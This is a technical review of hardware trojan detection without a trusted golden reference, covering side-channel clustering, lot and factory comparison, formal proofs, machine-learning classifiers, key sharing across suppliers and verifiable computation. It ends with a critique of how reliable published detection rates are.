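In three studies from 2026, Mahsa Tahghigh and Hassan Salmani of Howard University tried to find trojans from electromagnetic emissions without using the design at all. All three used AES encryption circuits on FPGAs and fitted Gaussian mixture models to the recordings. Such a model describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

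f(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of the data in cluster k, μₖ is the cluster's centre, and Σₖ describes its spread. More clusters always allow a closer fit, so the researchers use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better, to decide whether an extra one is justified. The BIC is q ln n − 2 ln L, where q is the number of adjustable values in the model, n is the number of data points, and L measures how well the model fits.

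*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* looks for trojans that switch on during some recordings and not others. A wavelet transform turns each recording into a picture of how its energy is spread over time and frequency. A neural network designed for image recognition reduces the picture to 512 numbers. Principal component analysis keeps the 64 to 87 combinations of those numbers that account for 90% of the variation, and a weighted sum reduces them to one. The mixture model groups the recordings by that number, and the largest cluster counts as normal.

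The chip is suspect if adding a second cluster improves the BIC by at least 10 and β, the average probability that a recording is abnormal, is at least 0.2. If β is below 0.3, the clusters must also be well separated or the result must hold under other settings.

| Trojan | When it was active | Improvement in BIC | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −19 | 0 |
| Key leak | From about halfway through 1,000 encryptions | 2,760 | 0.50 |
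| Key leak | In two separate periods | 3,251 | 0.40 |
| Disables encryption | In 106 of 1,000 encryptions | 194 | 0.21 |
| Disables encryption | For any input from a chosen set | 135 | 0.35 |

The rule flagged all four trojans and passed the clean circuit, but one detection depended on a sorting error. The trojan that was active in 106 encryptions should have produced a β of about 0.11, well below the limit. β reached 0.21 only because the model classed about twice that many recordings as abnormal. If a trojan is active in only 2% to 5% of recordings, the range expected in the paper, and the model sorts them perfectly, the rule will pass the chip. Lowering the limit would help, but it would also make the test more likely to flag clean chips that normally operate in two distinct modes.

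The method assumes that a clean chip's recordings form one cluster. But recordings from a chip with an always-on trojan also form one cluster, because the trojan affects them all alike. The same is true if a trojan never switches on during the test.

For always-on trojans, *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* therefore looks for structure that persists. The researchers divide recordings into short windows, calculate a spectrum for each, and repeat this with windows of other lengths. For every length, they divide the average strength at each frequency by its variance across 500 recordings, which highlights emissions that hardly change. They then fit a mixture model and count its clusters. In the clean circuit, the count fell as the windows became longer. With a key-leaking trojan, it stayed lower and steadier, at about three for medium-length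 windows. The researchers suggest that the trojan's constant activity masks the changing phases of encryption.

Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, tested a key-leaking trojan of the same type and a 101-gate ring oscillator that ran independently of the encryption. They capped the number of clusters at ten and measured how often the model reached the cap and how much the count varied between runs. For the clean circuit, the count seldom reached ten and varied more. The key-leaking trojan kept the count near ten at every window length, while the ring oscillator did so mainly with short windows.

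The key-leaking trojan thus produced unusually few clusters in one study and nearly the maximum in the other. In both, the count hardly changed with window length, so steadiness may be the better sign of a trojan. But neither study gives a fixed limit on how little the count can vary before a chip is suspect. The researchers recognised the infected circuits by comparing them with the clean version, which they could load onto an FPGA. A buyer with one finished chip can't do that, and would need another source for how much a clean chip's count should vary. Until someone sets a limit that works on unfamiliar designs, these methods for always-on trojans still need a golden reference to determine whether a chip is infected.

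## Can a group of chips serve as its own reference?

A buyer with many copies of a chip can compare them with each other. If only some contain a trojan, those chips should differ from the rest, and the tester doesn't need to know beforehand what a clean one looks like. Such a population comparison usually has four steps:

1. The tester runs the same program on every chip and records a side channel.
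2. A computer reduces each recording to a few numbers, often by principal component analysis, so that each chip becomes a point on a chart.
3. A clustering program groups points that lie close together. One common program, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving.
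4. The tester suspects any chip that lies far from the others. If there are several clusters, the tester suspects the smaller ones.

The method appeals to buyers who have no design files. *Trusted Electronic Systems with Untrusted COTS*, for example, describes clustering commercial off-the-shelf chips by their power signatures to isolate the ones with trojans. But the fourth step depends on an assumption about how many chips the attacker infected.

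### One lot, three attacks

Suppose a buyer receives a batch of 100 chips. As before, clean chips draw 100 mA on average, with a standard deviation of 2 mA. The trojan adds 10 mA, which is unrealistically large but keeps the readings of clean and infected chips from overlapping much.

If 5 chips are infected, the tester sees 95 readings around 100 mA and 5 around 110 mA. The five stand out, and the tester is right to flag them.

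If 50 chips are infected, the tester sees two groups of equal size, and the readings don't show which one is clean. Lower current draw may suggest that a group is clean, since a trojan usually adds gates, but an attacker can also remove gates, and most fingerprints offer no such hint. Both groups could even be clean if they came from production runs that turned out differently.

If all 100 chips are infected, the tester sees one group around 110 mA with no outliers, and the lot passes.

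The ambiguity is easy to see in a formula. If a share f of the chips is infected and the trojan adds T to the clean average C, the readings follow the distribution

p(x) = (1 − f) · N(x; C, σ²) + f · N(x; C + T, σ²)

where N is a bell curve with the given average and variance. Now suppose instead that clean chips average C + T, the trojan *lowers* the current by T, and the infected share is 1 − f. The formula gives exactly the same distribution. Five infected chips among 95 clean ones therefore look the same as five clean chips among 95 infected ones. A tester who rejects the smaller group is assuming that f is below one half. If that is wrong, the tester throws away the only clean chips in the lot.

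Looking for outliers without forming clusters relies on the same assumption. Suppose 20 of the 100 chips are infected and the tester flags any chip more than three standard deviations from the average. The infected chips raise the average to 102 mA and the standard deviation to about 4.5 mA. At 110 mA, they are only 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so they pass. The tester can instead use the median, which rises only to about 100.6 mA, and a similar measure of spread around it. But these measures are reliable only while fewer than half the chips are infected.

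A foundry has little reason to keep the infected share that low, because infecting every chip is cheaper than infecting only some. Population comparison works best against partial infection, the more expensive attack, and fails when every chip is infected.

More sophisticated statistics don't remove the problem. Tahghigh and Salmani fitted Gaussian mixture models to features of a single chip's emissions, but such models can also sort chips. The two researchers had earlier proposed using one to find trojans in manufactured chips without a reference. The ICCAD session page *Exploring Attack Vectors and Resilient Defense Strategies in Microelectronics* (2024) lists Salmani's talk on that proposal.

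When each data point is one chip's current, a second cluster adds three adjustable values to the model: an average, a spread and a share of the chips. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the improvement in fit must outweigh a penalty of 3 × ln 100, or about 14. For the lot with five infected chips, the improvement is about 40, so the method correctly selects two clusters, with estimated shares of 5% and 95%. But it doesn't identify which cluster is clean, and when every chip is infected, it selects only one cluster.

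### Clustering reflected radio waves

Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*, tested clustering on 100 real boards. They directed a steady 3 GHz radio wave at each chip and recorded the reflection, or backscatter. A gate reflects the wave slightly differently when its output is 1 than when it is 0, because its electrical impedance changes. Gates switch in time with the clock, so the reflection's spectrum has peaks on either side of 3 GHz, offset from it by multiples of the clock frequency.

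A dormant trojan's trigger keeps checking for its activation condition, so the trigger's gates switch and change these peaks. Backscattering has two advantages over measuring current. A switching gate draws only a short burst of current, but its new impedance lasts for the rest of the clock cycle. The tester can also strengthen the reflection by transmitting a stronger wave.

The researchers measured the first 40 peaks for each board and compared each with the next:

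yⱼ = 10 log₁₀(hⱼ₊₁ / hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the strength of peak j. If the probe is a little farther from one board, all its peaks weaken by the same factor and the ratios stay the same. A computer reduced the 39 ratios to 10 or 12 numbers, and k-means sorted the boards into six clusters, deliberately more than expected. The program then merged clusters whose centres were close together. If more than one group remained, the researchers concluded that the batch contained infected boards.

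The boards carried FPGAs, and the researchers loaded each one at random with either a clean design or an infected one. They tried nine trojans in three circuits: AES encryption, a small processor and a serial port. The trojans made the circuits 1.8% to 3.3% larger, and none was active. The program separated the clean boards from the infected ones without error. It still did so when the researchers shrank one trojan's trigger to 0.19% of the circuit, though they left its payload at full size.

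The boards were physically different, so this is good evidence that a dormant trojan can stand out against real process variation. But separating two groups doesn't show which is clean. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the accuracy using their own record of which boards they had infected, which a buyer doesn't have.

They also mixed clean and infected boards in every batch, so the experiment can't show how often the program would raise a false alarm on a clean batch. The merging rule could cause some false alarms. It averages the distances from each centre to its two nearest neighbours, then links centres that are closer together than that average. Suppose the six centres of a clean batch lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The average is about 1.4, so the last centre is too far from its neighbour to be linked, and the program reports a second group. Making the chips more alike wouldn't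 necessarily help, because halving all the distances would also halve the average.

### When most of the data is infected

Ghimire, Alkurdi and colleagues (2025), in *A Golden-Free Unsupervised ML-Assisted Security Approach for Detection of IC Hardware Trojans*, used 32 custom chips made in a 90-nanometre process. Each had eight ring oscillators, whose frequencies change when nearby switching disturbs the power supply. The researchers could turn the trojans on each chip on and off, so every chip supplied 2 clean records and 23 infected ones. Unlike the trojans in the backscattering test, these had to be active, and the researchers considered the effect of an inactive one negligible.

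They tried three clustering programs, each of which sorted the records into four clusters. The best result came from BIRCH, which was 93% accurate on data from 24 chips. Accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because 92% of the records were infected and labeling every record infected would have been 92% accurate. BIRCH did much better than that, detecting about 93% of the infected records and wrongly flagging only about 5% of the clean ones.

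Even so, these rates imply that nearly half the records in the supposedly clean cluster were infected. The 24 chips supplied 48 clean records and 552 infected ones. About 46 of the clean records ended up in the clean cluster, along with about 39 infected ones, which is 7% of the 552.

The clean cluster therefore contained only about 14% of the records. In the published plots, one cluster counts as clean and the other three as infected. If the same was true here, at least one infected cluster was larger than the clean one, and a tester who assumed that the largest cluster was clean would have been wrong. Ghimire and colleagues avoided this by using the known labels to name the clusters.

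### Destroying one chip from each cluster

Nguyen and colleagues suggest identifying the clean cluster by taking apart one chip from each cluster and applying the result to the rest of that cluster. They did not try this, but it would resolve all three of the earlier cases. With 5 or 50 infected chips, the inspector would destroy two chips, one from each cluster. With 100, there is only one cluster, and any chip from it would contain the trojan. Random sampling needs about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding a trojan that is in 1% of a large batch, so the cluster method could require taking apart far fewer chips.

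The inspector no longer has to assume that most of the chips are clean, but now needs a trusted layout file or some other way to recognise a clean chip. Clustering reduces the number of chips the inspector must compare with that reference.

The method also assumes that each cluster contains only one kind of chip. In Ghimire and colleagues' data, a record drawn at random from the clean cluster has a 54% chance of being clean. If clusters of chips were mixed to the same degree, the inspector would more often than not approve a cluster in which almost half the chips were infected.

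Small trojans make mixed clusters likely. In the running example, a trojan that adds 0.1 mA shifts a chip's current by a twentieth of a standard deviation, so clean and infected chips form a single cluster. If 5 of the 100 chips are infected, destroying one to inspect it has a 5% chance of finding the trojan, the same as without clustering. A fingerprint with more readings might separate clean chips from infected ones, but an attacker can defeat clustering with a trojan whose effect on the chosen side channel is indistinguishable from process variation.

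The inspector can guard against mixed clusters by taking apart several chips from each and by dividing the lot into more clusters than seem necessary. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, none of the six original clusters contained both clean and infected boards. Taking apart one board from each would have destroyed 6 of the 100 boards and made the merging rule unnecessary.

### Comparing lots made at different times

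In *Extraction of intrinsic structure for Hardware Trojan detection* (2015) and *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification* (2017), Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine assume instead that a trojan would be in a whole production lot. They consider it unrealistic to infect just one chip, given how factories make and distribute them. Comparing chips within an infected lot would not reveal the trojan, so they compare one lot with another.

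Their method requires an array of 60 ring oscillators spread across each chip. Extra logic lowers the supply voltage around it even when the logic is idle, and a lower voltage slows the oscillators. In one test on FPGAs, adding a trojan lengthened the period of the nearest oscillator by 150 picoseconds and those of the others by about 20. But periods could differ by more than 500 picoseconds between boards, so the researchers had to average over many chips. They describe the period of oscillator i on a given chip as

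Pᵢ = P̄ + a + bᵢ + Δᵢ

Here P̄ is the average over all oscillators and chips, a is the chip's deviation in overall speed, bᵢ is random local variation, and Δᵢ is the effect of the oscillator's position in the design. Averaged over a large lot, a and bᵢ come close to zero, which leaves Δᵢ. A trojan changes Δᵢ for the oscillators near it. To compare a new lot with a reference lot, the tester calculates for each oscillator

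wᵢ = (Δᵢ,ref − Δᵢ,new) / √(s²ᵢ,ref/m + s²ᵢ,new/m)

where m is the number of chips in each lot and s is the standard deviation between them. A large value, positive or negative, means that the lots differ by more than chance would explain.

Lecomte and colleagues propose using as the reference the first production run or a test run, which they think an attacker is less likely to infect. An inspector first checks some chips from that run. The researchers then expect later lots from the same foundry, or from another with a similar process, to match the reference.

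The 2015 study used 30 FPGA boards, with 15 in each lot. The trojan was a 64-bit shift register, about 2.7% of the size of the encryption circuit. The test located it correctly, and no oscillator in a clean lot exceeded the limit. The researchers also pooled the two lots and split the boards into two clusters with k-means. If the lots match, each cluster should contain about equal numbers of boards from both.

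With a 5% limit on each of 60 oscillators, a clean lot would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm if the oscillators varied independently. The 2017 paper, which reports experiments on 24 boards, therefore sets the limit by comparing each oscillator's result with those of the others. This assumes that the trojan affects only a few oscillators, which is the clean-majority premise applied to regions of a chip instead of whole chips.

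To study the effect of lot size, Lecomte and colleagues drew reference and test lots from 19 boards. Their score was the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. It reached 100% for the 64-bit trojan. For an 8-bit trojan it exceeded 80%, while the ordinary test scored less than 20%. But any two lots of ten or more had to share boards. With 19 in each, both lots consisted of the same boards loaded with different designs, so there were no manufacturing differences between them. Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that independent lots would need more chips to average out process variation. Real production runs may also differ in ways that reloading a board can't reproduce.

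Comparing lots can expose a foundry that delivers clean chips at first and adds a trojan later, but not one that alters the masks from the beginning, because the reference lot then contains the same trojan. Starting early is also cheaper for the attacker, since later lots normally use the same masks and a change would require new ones. The buyer therefore has to catch that attack by inspecting the first lot. Without that inspection, a difference between lots shows only that something changed. The foundry could have added a trojan, removed one, or made an ordinary improvement to its process.

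### Comparing factories

A buyer could also have the design made by two foundries. Even if one foundry infects every chip it makes, the other is unlikely to add the same trojan independently, so comparing their chips could expose the attack without taking any apart.

Clustering chips from two foundries would probably produce one cluster for each, whether or not either foundry had added a trojan. Helinski and colleagues could identify a chip's foundry almost perfectly from its electrical measurements. Moving to another foundry also usually requires a new layout, which can change the supply voltage across the chip. In Lecomte and colleagues' experiments, an encryption circuit lowered the voltage around it by up to 80 millivolts or more, compared with 12 for the trojan in their earlier test, and the pattern of the drop changed when they arranged the same circuit differently.

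The buyer could try to correct for these differences with process monitors and a simulation of each layout, but would then have to trust the monitors and each foundry's transistor model. Even a perfect correction would only show that the factories' chips differ. With three factories, the buyer could reject the one whose chips differ from the others'. This assumes that at most one factory is dishonest, or at least that dishonest ones don't coordinate, and it misses a trojan already in the design sent to all three. The buyer also can't compare factories for a chip that only one can make.

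## What can be checked when even the design is not trusted?

If the designer is a suspect, the trojan may already be in the design code. The netlist, the layout file and every simulation based on them would then contain it too. The tester can still compare the chip or its design with a statement of what it should do, or with something another party made independently.

A chip can meet its specification and still do something else, so engineers also write checks for particular kinds of harm, but each check catches only the kind it was written for. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. One check for leaked keys caught a trojan in an encryption circuit but missed a similar one. A later check caught both but missed trojans that degrade the chip.

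### Comparing two copies of one design

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, use a rule that doesn't specify the circuit's function. Many accelerators, circuits that perform one kind of calculation for a larger chip, should give results that depend only on the current input. For example, an encryption circuit should encrypt a given block with a given key the same way every time, regardless of how many blocks came before. A trojan triggered by a counter or a sequence of inputs breaks this rule.

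To check the rule, a program compares two copies of the same design. Both receive the same inputs, but their registers may start with different contents. If F(x, s) is the circuit's response to input x when its registers start in state s, the program tries to prove that

F(x, s₁) = F(x, s₂) for every x, s₁ and s₂

Suppose a circuit combines an 8-bit input x with an 8-bit key k by flipping each bit of x where k has a 1. A trojan counts the encryptions in a 64-bit counter and flips the last bit of the output when the counter reaches its maximum. At 100 million encryptions per second, a tester would wait more than 5,800 years for a wrong result. The program can start one copy of the circuit with the counter at its maximum and another with the counter at zero. If x is 10110010 and k is 01100001, the copies output 11010010 and 11010011, which exposes the trojan. The comparison doesn't need a trojan-free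 copy, because the trojan is active in only one of the two.

The program doesn't try the starting states one by one. It treats them as unknowns in a logical formula, and either finds values for which the copies disagree or proves that there are none. Because some trojans leak a key without changing the output, it also compares the registers:

1. The program lists the registers and outputs that the inputs can affect within one clock cycle, and proves that they agree in both copies.
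2. Assuming that these agree, it proves the same for the registers and outputs affected one cycle later, and continues until it has covered everything the inputs can reach.
3. It reports any registers and outputs that the inputs never reach, for an engineer to examine.

Duque Antón and colleagues tested 28 infected accelerators from Trust-Hub, 25 for AES encryption and 3 for RSA. They found every trojan: 23 in the first step, four in the second and one in the third. One of these trojans waits for four particular blocks in a fixed order, then shifts key bits through an extra register so that the chip's power use reveals them. The encrypted output stays correct, but the register differs between the copies. Each proof took one to three seconds. The clean versions passed, although the RSA circuits produced two false alarms the researchers had to resolve by hand.

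### Which trojans pass the proof?

The proof shows only that earlier inputs don't affect the circuit's behaviour. A combinational trojan, which has no memory, can corrupt the result for one particular 128-bit block, and both copies will then give the same wrong answer. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three Trust-Hub accelerators with trojans of this type. An always-on leak, such as a wire that constantly carries a key bit to an antenna, can also pass because it is present in both copies regardless of earlier inputs.

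The method examines design code, so it also misses anything the synthesis software or the foundry adds later. It doesn't suit processors, which remember the results of earlier instructions. The researchers tested one such circuit, a serial port, and found the trojan after dealing with three false alarms. They leave the others to future work. An engineer who judges an alarm false can tell the program to assume that the register involved holds the same value in both copies. If that judgement is wrong, the assumption may hide a trojan.

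### Learning from labelled designs

A classifier needs no such rule, because it learns from examples how infected designs differ from clean ones. The one that Yasaei and colleagues built works in three stages:

1. A program turns the design into a graph. Each node is a signal, a constant or an operation, and each connection shows that one value depends on another.
2. Every node starts with a list of numbers that encodes its type. A neural network repeatedly mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so that they come to describe the surrounding circuit.
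3. The network keeps the nodes that it scores as most important, combines their numbers into one list for the whole design, and calculates the probability that the design is infected.

Each round of mixing in the second stage follows the formula

X′ = σ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) X W)

Here X holds the nodes' current numbers, and X′ holds the new ones. A records which nodes are connected, I adds each node's own numbers to the mixture, and D adjusts for how many connections a node has. W contains the weights the network learns, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels, "clean" or "infected", as closely as possible.

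The researchers assembled 132 designs, 47 clean and 85 infected. They trained the network on all but one basic circuit, tested it on the versions of the circuit left out, and repeated this for five circuits. On design code, it detected 97% of the infected designs, and 92% of the designs it flagged were infected. On netlists, which are much larger and reveal less about a circuit's purpose, the figures were 84% and 91%. If the results for design code held for the whole collection, the network would flag about 7 of the 47 clean designs, a false alarm rate of 15%.

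Yasaei and colleagues call their method golden-reference-free because it needs no clean version of the design under test, but it still relies on labelled examples as a reference. Somebody had to know that the 47 designs were clean, and if one of them contained an unnoticed trojan, training would teach the network to accept it. The researchers made some of the infected examples by moving trojans from one circuit to another, so leaving out one circuit doesn't necessarily remove its trojans from the training data.

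Language models make it easy to produce many more examples. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, took about 4,000 designs from public code and teaching materials and had GPT-4.1 insert four kinds of trojan into them. A language model trained on hardware code turned each design into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to sort the lists. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with P, the share of flagged items that are really infected:

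F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier scored 0.99 on the held-out fifth of the data, but about 80% of the designs were infected, so flagging every design would score 0.89. The clean designs came from a collection and were selected for that collection because they worked correctly, which doesn't rule out dormant trojans. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojans for both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would recognise another attacker's trojans.

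### How classifiers do on unfamiliar designs

Trust-Hub contains several infected versions of the same circuit, which can make a classifier look better than it is. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured this effect on 16 netlists derived from five circuits. They trained two standard classifiers, random forest and XGBoost, to label each gate as clean or part of a trojan, and varied only which gates they held back for testing.

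| Most similar material in the training data | Random forest: trojan gates found | Random forest: F1 | XGBoost: trojan gates found | XGBoost: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other gates from the same netlist | 85% | 0.91 | 94% | 0.95 |
| Other versions of the same circuit, if there were any | 57% | 0.64 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Only different circuits | 39% | 0.46 | 55% | 0.46 |

The results for unfamiliar circuits matter most to a buyer with a new design, and they varied widely. The programs found at least 92% of the trojan gates in one such circuit and at most 20% in another. Five circuits from one cell library are too few to predict performance elsewhere, as the researchers acknowledge, but the drop occurred for both programs in all five. Familiar circuits may have improved many earlier results. *SALTY* (2025) lists six previous detectors, four of which were trained on data that included the same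 family of circuits as the test.

Newer methods differ in how well they locate trojans in hidden test cases. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) describes a contest that supplied labelled netlists for training and kept other test cases hidden. A classifier based on BERT, an early language model, located the trojans in the hidden cases only moderately well, while the paper's own method, LoRD, was nearly perfect.

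Design size is another obstacle. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, note that public test circuits usually have thousands of gates, while commercial designs have millions or more. They inserted trojan-like structures into netlists with up to 1.8 million nodes, and leading graph-based classifiers failed to detect them. Splitting a large design into pieces saves memory but can separate a trigger from its payload. A suspect designer can also run a published classifier on the infected design and revise the trojan until the classifier misses it.

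### Testing a processor without seeing its design

The buyer of an off-the-shelf processor usually has no design to classify. But the manufacturer does publish the instruction set, the list of commands that the processor's software can use. *COVERT* uses an open-source processor with the same or a similar instruction set as a guide to where triggers might be:

1. The tester simulates the open-source processor running ordinary programs and records how often each internal signal takes its rarer value.
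2. A program traces each rare signal back through the design, and a language model describes the event behind it, such as an attempt to read memory at an invalid address.
3. The language model writes a short program intended to cause that event.
4. The tester runs it on the simulated open-source processor. If it fails, the language model receives the error messages or examples of successful programs and tries again.
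5. The tester runs the successful programs on the processor under suspicion.

The researchers generated programs from one open-source processor and ran them on two others. On a processor with the same instruction set but a different internal organisation, the programs triggered 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83%. On a processor with a similar instruction set, they triggered 86 of 101, after the language model had translated some of them. The researchers also combined events into sequences, like those that might trigger a trojan with memory. Coverage of these sequences ranged from about 60% to nearly 100% in different parts of the processor.

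These percentages measure possible triggers, and *COVERT* reports no test of how many trojans a buyer would catch. The "off-the-shelf" processors were simulations of open-source designs, so the researchers could see which events occurred. A buyer would see only the outputs and side channels. To notice a payload that corrupts results, the buyer would have to compare the outputs with what the instruction set requires. A payload that leaks data might not change the outputs.

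The events were also more common than an attacker would want. The rarest group included signals that took their less common value in up to 5% of cycles, and the researchers had excluded signals in the open-source processor that never changed while it ran ordinary programs. An attacker would prefer those unchanging signals, or a trigger such as one particular 64-bit number in a register, which no list of processor events would reveal.

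### Sharing a secret among suppliers

A buyer can also get the same function from several suppliers and compare the chips' outputs, which should agree even though their side channels differ. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) cites the Boeing 777's flight computer, which runs each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote. The vote protects against a minority of faulty or malicious processors, but it doesn't keep a key secret, because each processor has a copy and any one of them can leak it.

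The Myst system therefore gives each chip only a share of the key. Suppose the key is 42 and three chips hold the shares 83, 41 and 18. The shares add up to 142, and the last two digits of the sum are the key. Someone who knows only the first two shares learns nothing about the key, because the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different key.

In Myst, each chip i chooses a large random share xᵢ and calculates Yᵢ = xᵢ·G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve and recovering xᵢ from Yᵢ is infeasible. The sum of the Yᵢ is the public key Y. Before revealing its Yᵢ, each chip sends the others a hash, a short code that commits it to that value. Otherwise, a malicious chip could wait to see the others' values and then choose its own so that the attacker knows the private key for Y.

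To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends C₁ = r·G and C₂ = m + r·Y. Each chip returns Aᵢ = −xᵢ·C₁, and the receiving computer calculates

C₂ + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ = m + r·Y − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)·r·G = m

The chips never assemble the complete key. It stays secret as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised, and nobody needs to know which one. If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. That calculation fails if one attacker can reach all the suppliers. If the chips all come from one design house, Myst protects only against trojans added during manufacture. The operator must also load sound software, since an error there would affect every chip.

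Mavroudis and colleagues built a board with 120 smart cards in 40 groups, each with cards from three manufacturers. Using more than one card added less than 1% to decryption or signing time because the cards work in parallel, but the buyer pays for three cards instead of one. The whole board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second.

A malicious chip can still stop its group from working by not responding. Extra groups don't help if they all contain chips from the same compromised supplier. The operator can let any two of the three chips complete an operation, but then two malicious chips can recover the key.

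### Making an untrusted chip prove its results

A buyer with only one advanced supplier could repeat every calculation on a trusted chip, but that chip may be decades behind, and the system could run no faster than it does. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a system in which the untrusted chip produces a proof of each result, which the trusted chip can check with less work than repeating the calculation. This works even if the untrusted chip's designer was malicious, because the trusted chip checks the result against the intended calculation.

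The proof relies on random questions. Suppose the untrusted chip returns a total for g(a, b) = a + 3b + 2ab, summed over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 10. The trusted chip requests a formula h(a) that gives the sum over b for any a, and checks that h(0) + h(1) equals the returned total. The correct formula is h(a) = 4a + 3, which gives 3 + 7 = 10.

If the untrusted chip reports 11, it has to send a false formula, such as 5a + 3, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. The trusted chip then picks a random number, say 5, and the other chip must justify its value for h(5). The false formula gives 28, but the correct value is 23. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a false formula is almost certain to give a wrong value at a random point. Finally, the trusted chip replaces b with a random number too and calculates g itself.

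In the full protocol, the calculation consists of layers of additions and multiplications, with all numbers reduced modulo a large prime p. Questions of this kind turn a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs, which the trusted chip already has. For d layers with G operations each and an output of n numbers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than

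(log₂ n + 5d log₂ G) / p

with log₂ n rounded up. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations, an output of 16,384 numbers and p = 2^61 − 1, that is less than one in 10^15, however much computing power the attacker has.

The trusted chip still has to process all the inputs and outputs. In this example, it performs about 100,000 multiplications according to the paper's cost model, compared with about 164,000 for direct calculation if half the operations were multiplications. The untrusted chip also does much more work than it would without the proof. Wahby and colleagues therefore find that their system, Zebra, beats direct calculation on the trusted chip only if the untrusted chip's manufacturing process is more than a decade ahead and the task consists of tens of thousands of suitable arithmetic operations. With a 350-nanometre trusted chip and a 7-nanometre untrusted one, Zebra was two to three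 times better than direct calculation for large cases of one signal-processing task. These figures come from simulations and a cost model. Even when Zebra only matches direct calculation, it uses orders of magnitude more resources than running the task on the untrusted chip without a proof.

The trusted chip also needs random questions prepared in advance, which could fill a 10-terabyte drive every day. To save work, many trusted chips share the same sets of questions. Unlike in Myst, the chips' suppliers don't have to be independent of one another, but the untrusted chips must not be able to pass on questions they have seen. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that each untrusted chip can communicate only with its own trusted chip. This isolation also has to prevent leaks, because the proof shows only that a result is correct, not what else the untrusted chip does with the data.

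Engineers have since designed many chips that speed up the production of such proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) warns that proof methods change so quickly that a chip built for one method may be obsolete before it ships, and suggests programmable designs or existing AI chips instead. A buyer who distrusts those chips can still use them to produce proofs without any new risk of accepting a wrong result, as long as the chip that checks the proofs is trustworthy.

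## How far can reported detection rates be trusted?

The detection rates in the table below range from 39% to 100%, but the experiments behind them differ too much for a ranking of the methods. Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues, in *Hardware Security*, described most evaluations up to 2013 as informal and anecdotal. They proposed that researchers report both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Many later studies give both, though not always for the same kind of object. (A dash marks a missing or non-comparable figure.)

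| Study and method | Reference assumed | Tested on | Number tested | Trojan size | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues, power fingerprint | Destroyed samples | Simulation | – | From 0.01% | Trojans down to 0.01% | – |
| Puschner and colleagues, photographs | Layout file | Fabricated chips | 4 | Single cells | 37 of 40 | 517 of 3.4 million cells |
| Liu and colleagues, calibrated fingerprint | Simulation and process monitors | Fabricated chips | 120 | From one transistor | Almost as well as with golden chips | – |
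| *LASCA*, path delays | Design, and most of the chip's own paths | Simulation | 3 circuits | One gate | 86% of payloads | Unclear |
| Du and colleagues, regions compared | Clean chips or simulation | Simulation | 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| The same | Eight clean FPGAs | FPGAs | 10 | 0.08% | 2 of 2 | – |
| Hoque and colleagues, repeated operations | The same chip at another moment | FPGAs | 3 | 8-bit counter | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
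| Wang and colleagues, sensor array | The same chip before activation | Fabricated chip | 1 design | 1.1% to 7.6% | 4 of 4 | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues, clustering | The other boards | FPGAs | 100 | 1.8% to 3.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Ghimire and colleagues, clustering | The other records | Fabricated chips | 24 | – | 93% | 5% |
| Duque Antón and colleagues, formal proof | A rule about inputs | Design code | 28 designs | – | 28 of 28 | 2, resolved by hand |
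| Xiao and colleagues, random forest on unfamiliar circuits | Labelled designs | Netlists | 16 | 0.4% to 5.9% of gates | 39% of trojan gates | 0.3% of clean gates |

Du and colleagues calculated detection rates per chip, Puschner and colleagues per cell, and Xiao and colleagues per gate. A classifier that finds 39% of a trojan's gates may still expose the whole trojan, since an engineer can follow the wires from one flagged gate to the others. But a false alarm rate of 0.3% means about 3,000 false alarms in a netlist of a million gates.

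Some of the perfect scores come from very few devices. A test that catches two infected chips out of two could have a true detection rate as low as 22%, because a test with that rate would still catch both 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, a test that raises no false alarms on two clean chips could have a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

Only four rows come from fabricated chips. In one of these, Puschner and colleagues altered the layout files, not the silicon. The other three studies tested chips that contained real trojans, but the chips were made in 350, 90 and 65 nanometre processes, which are far from the newest.

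### Measuring the same device twice

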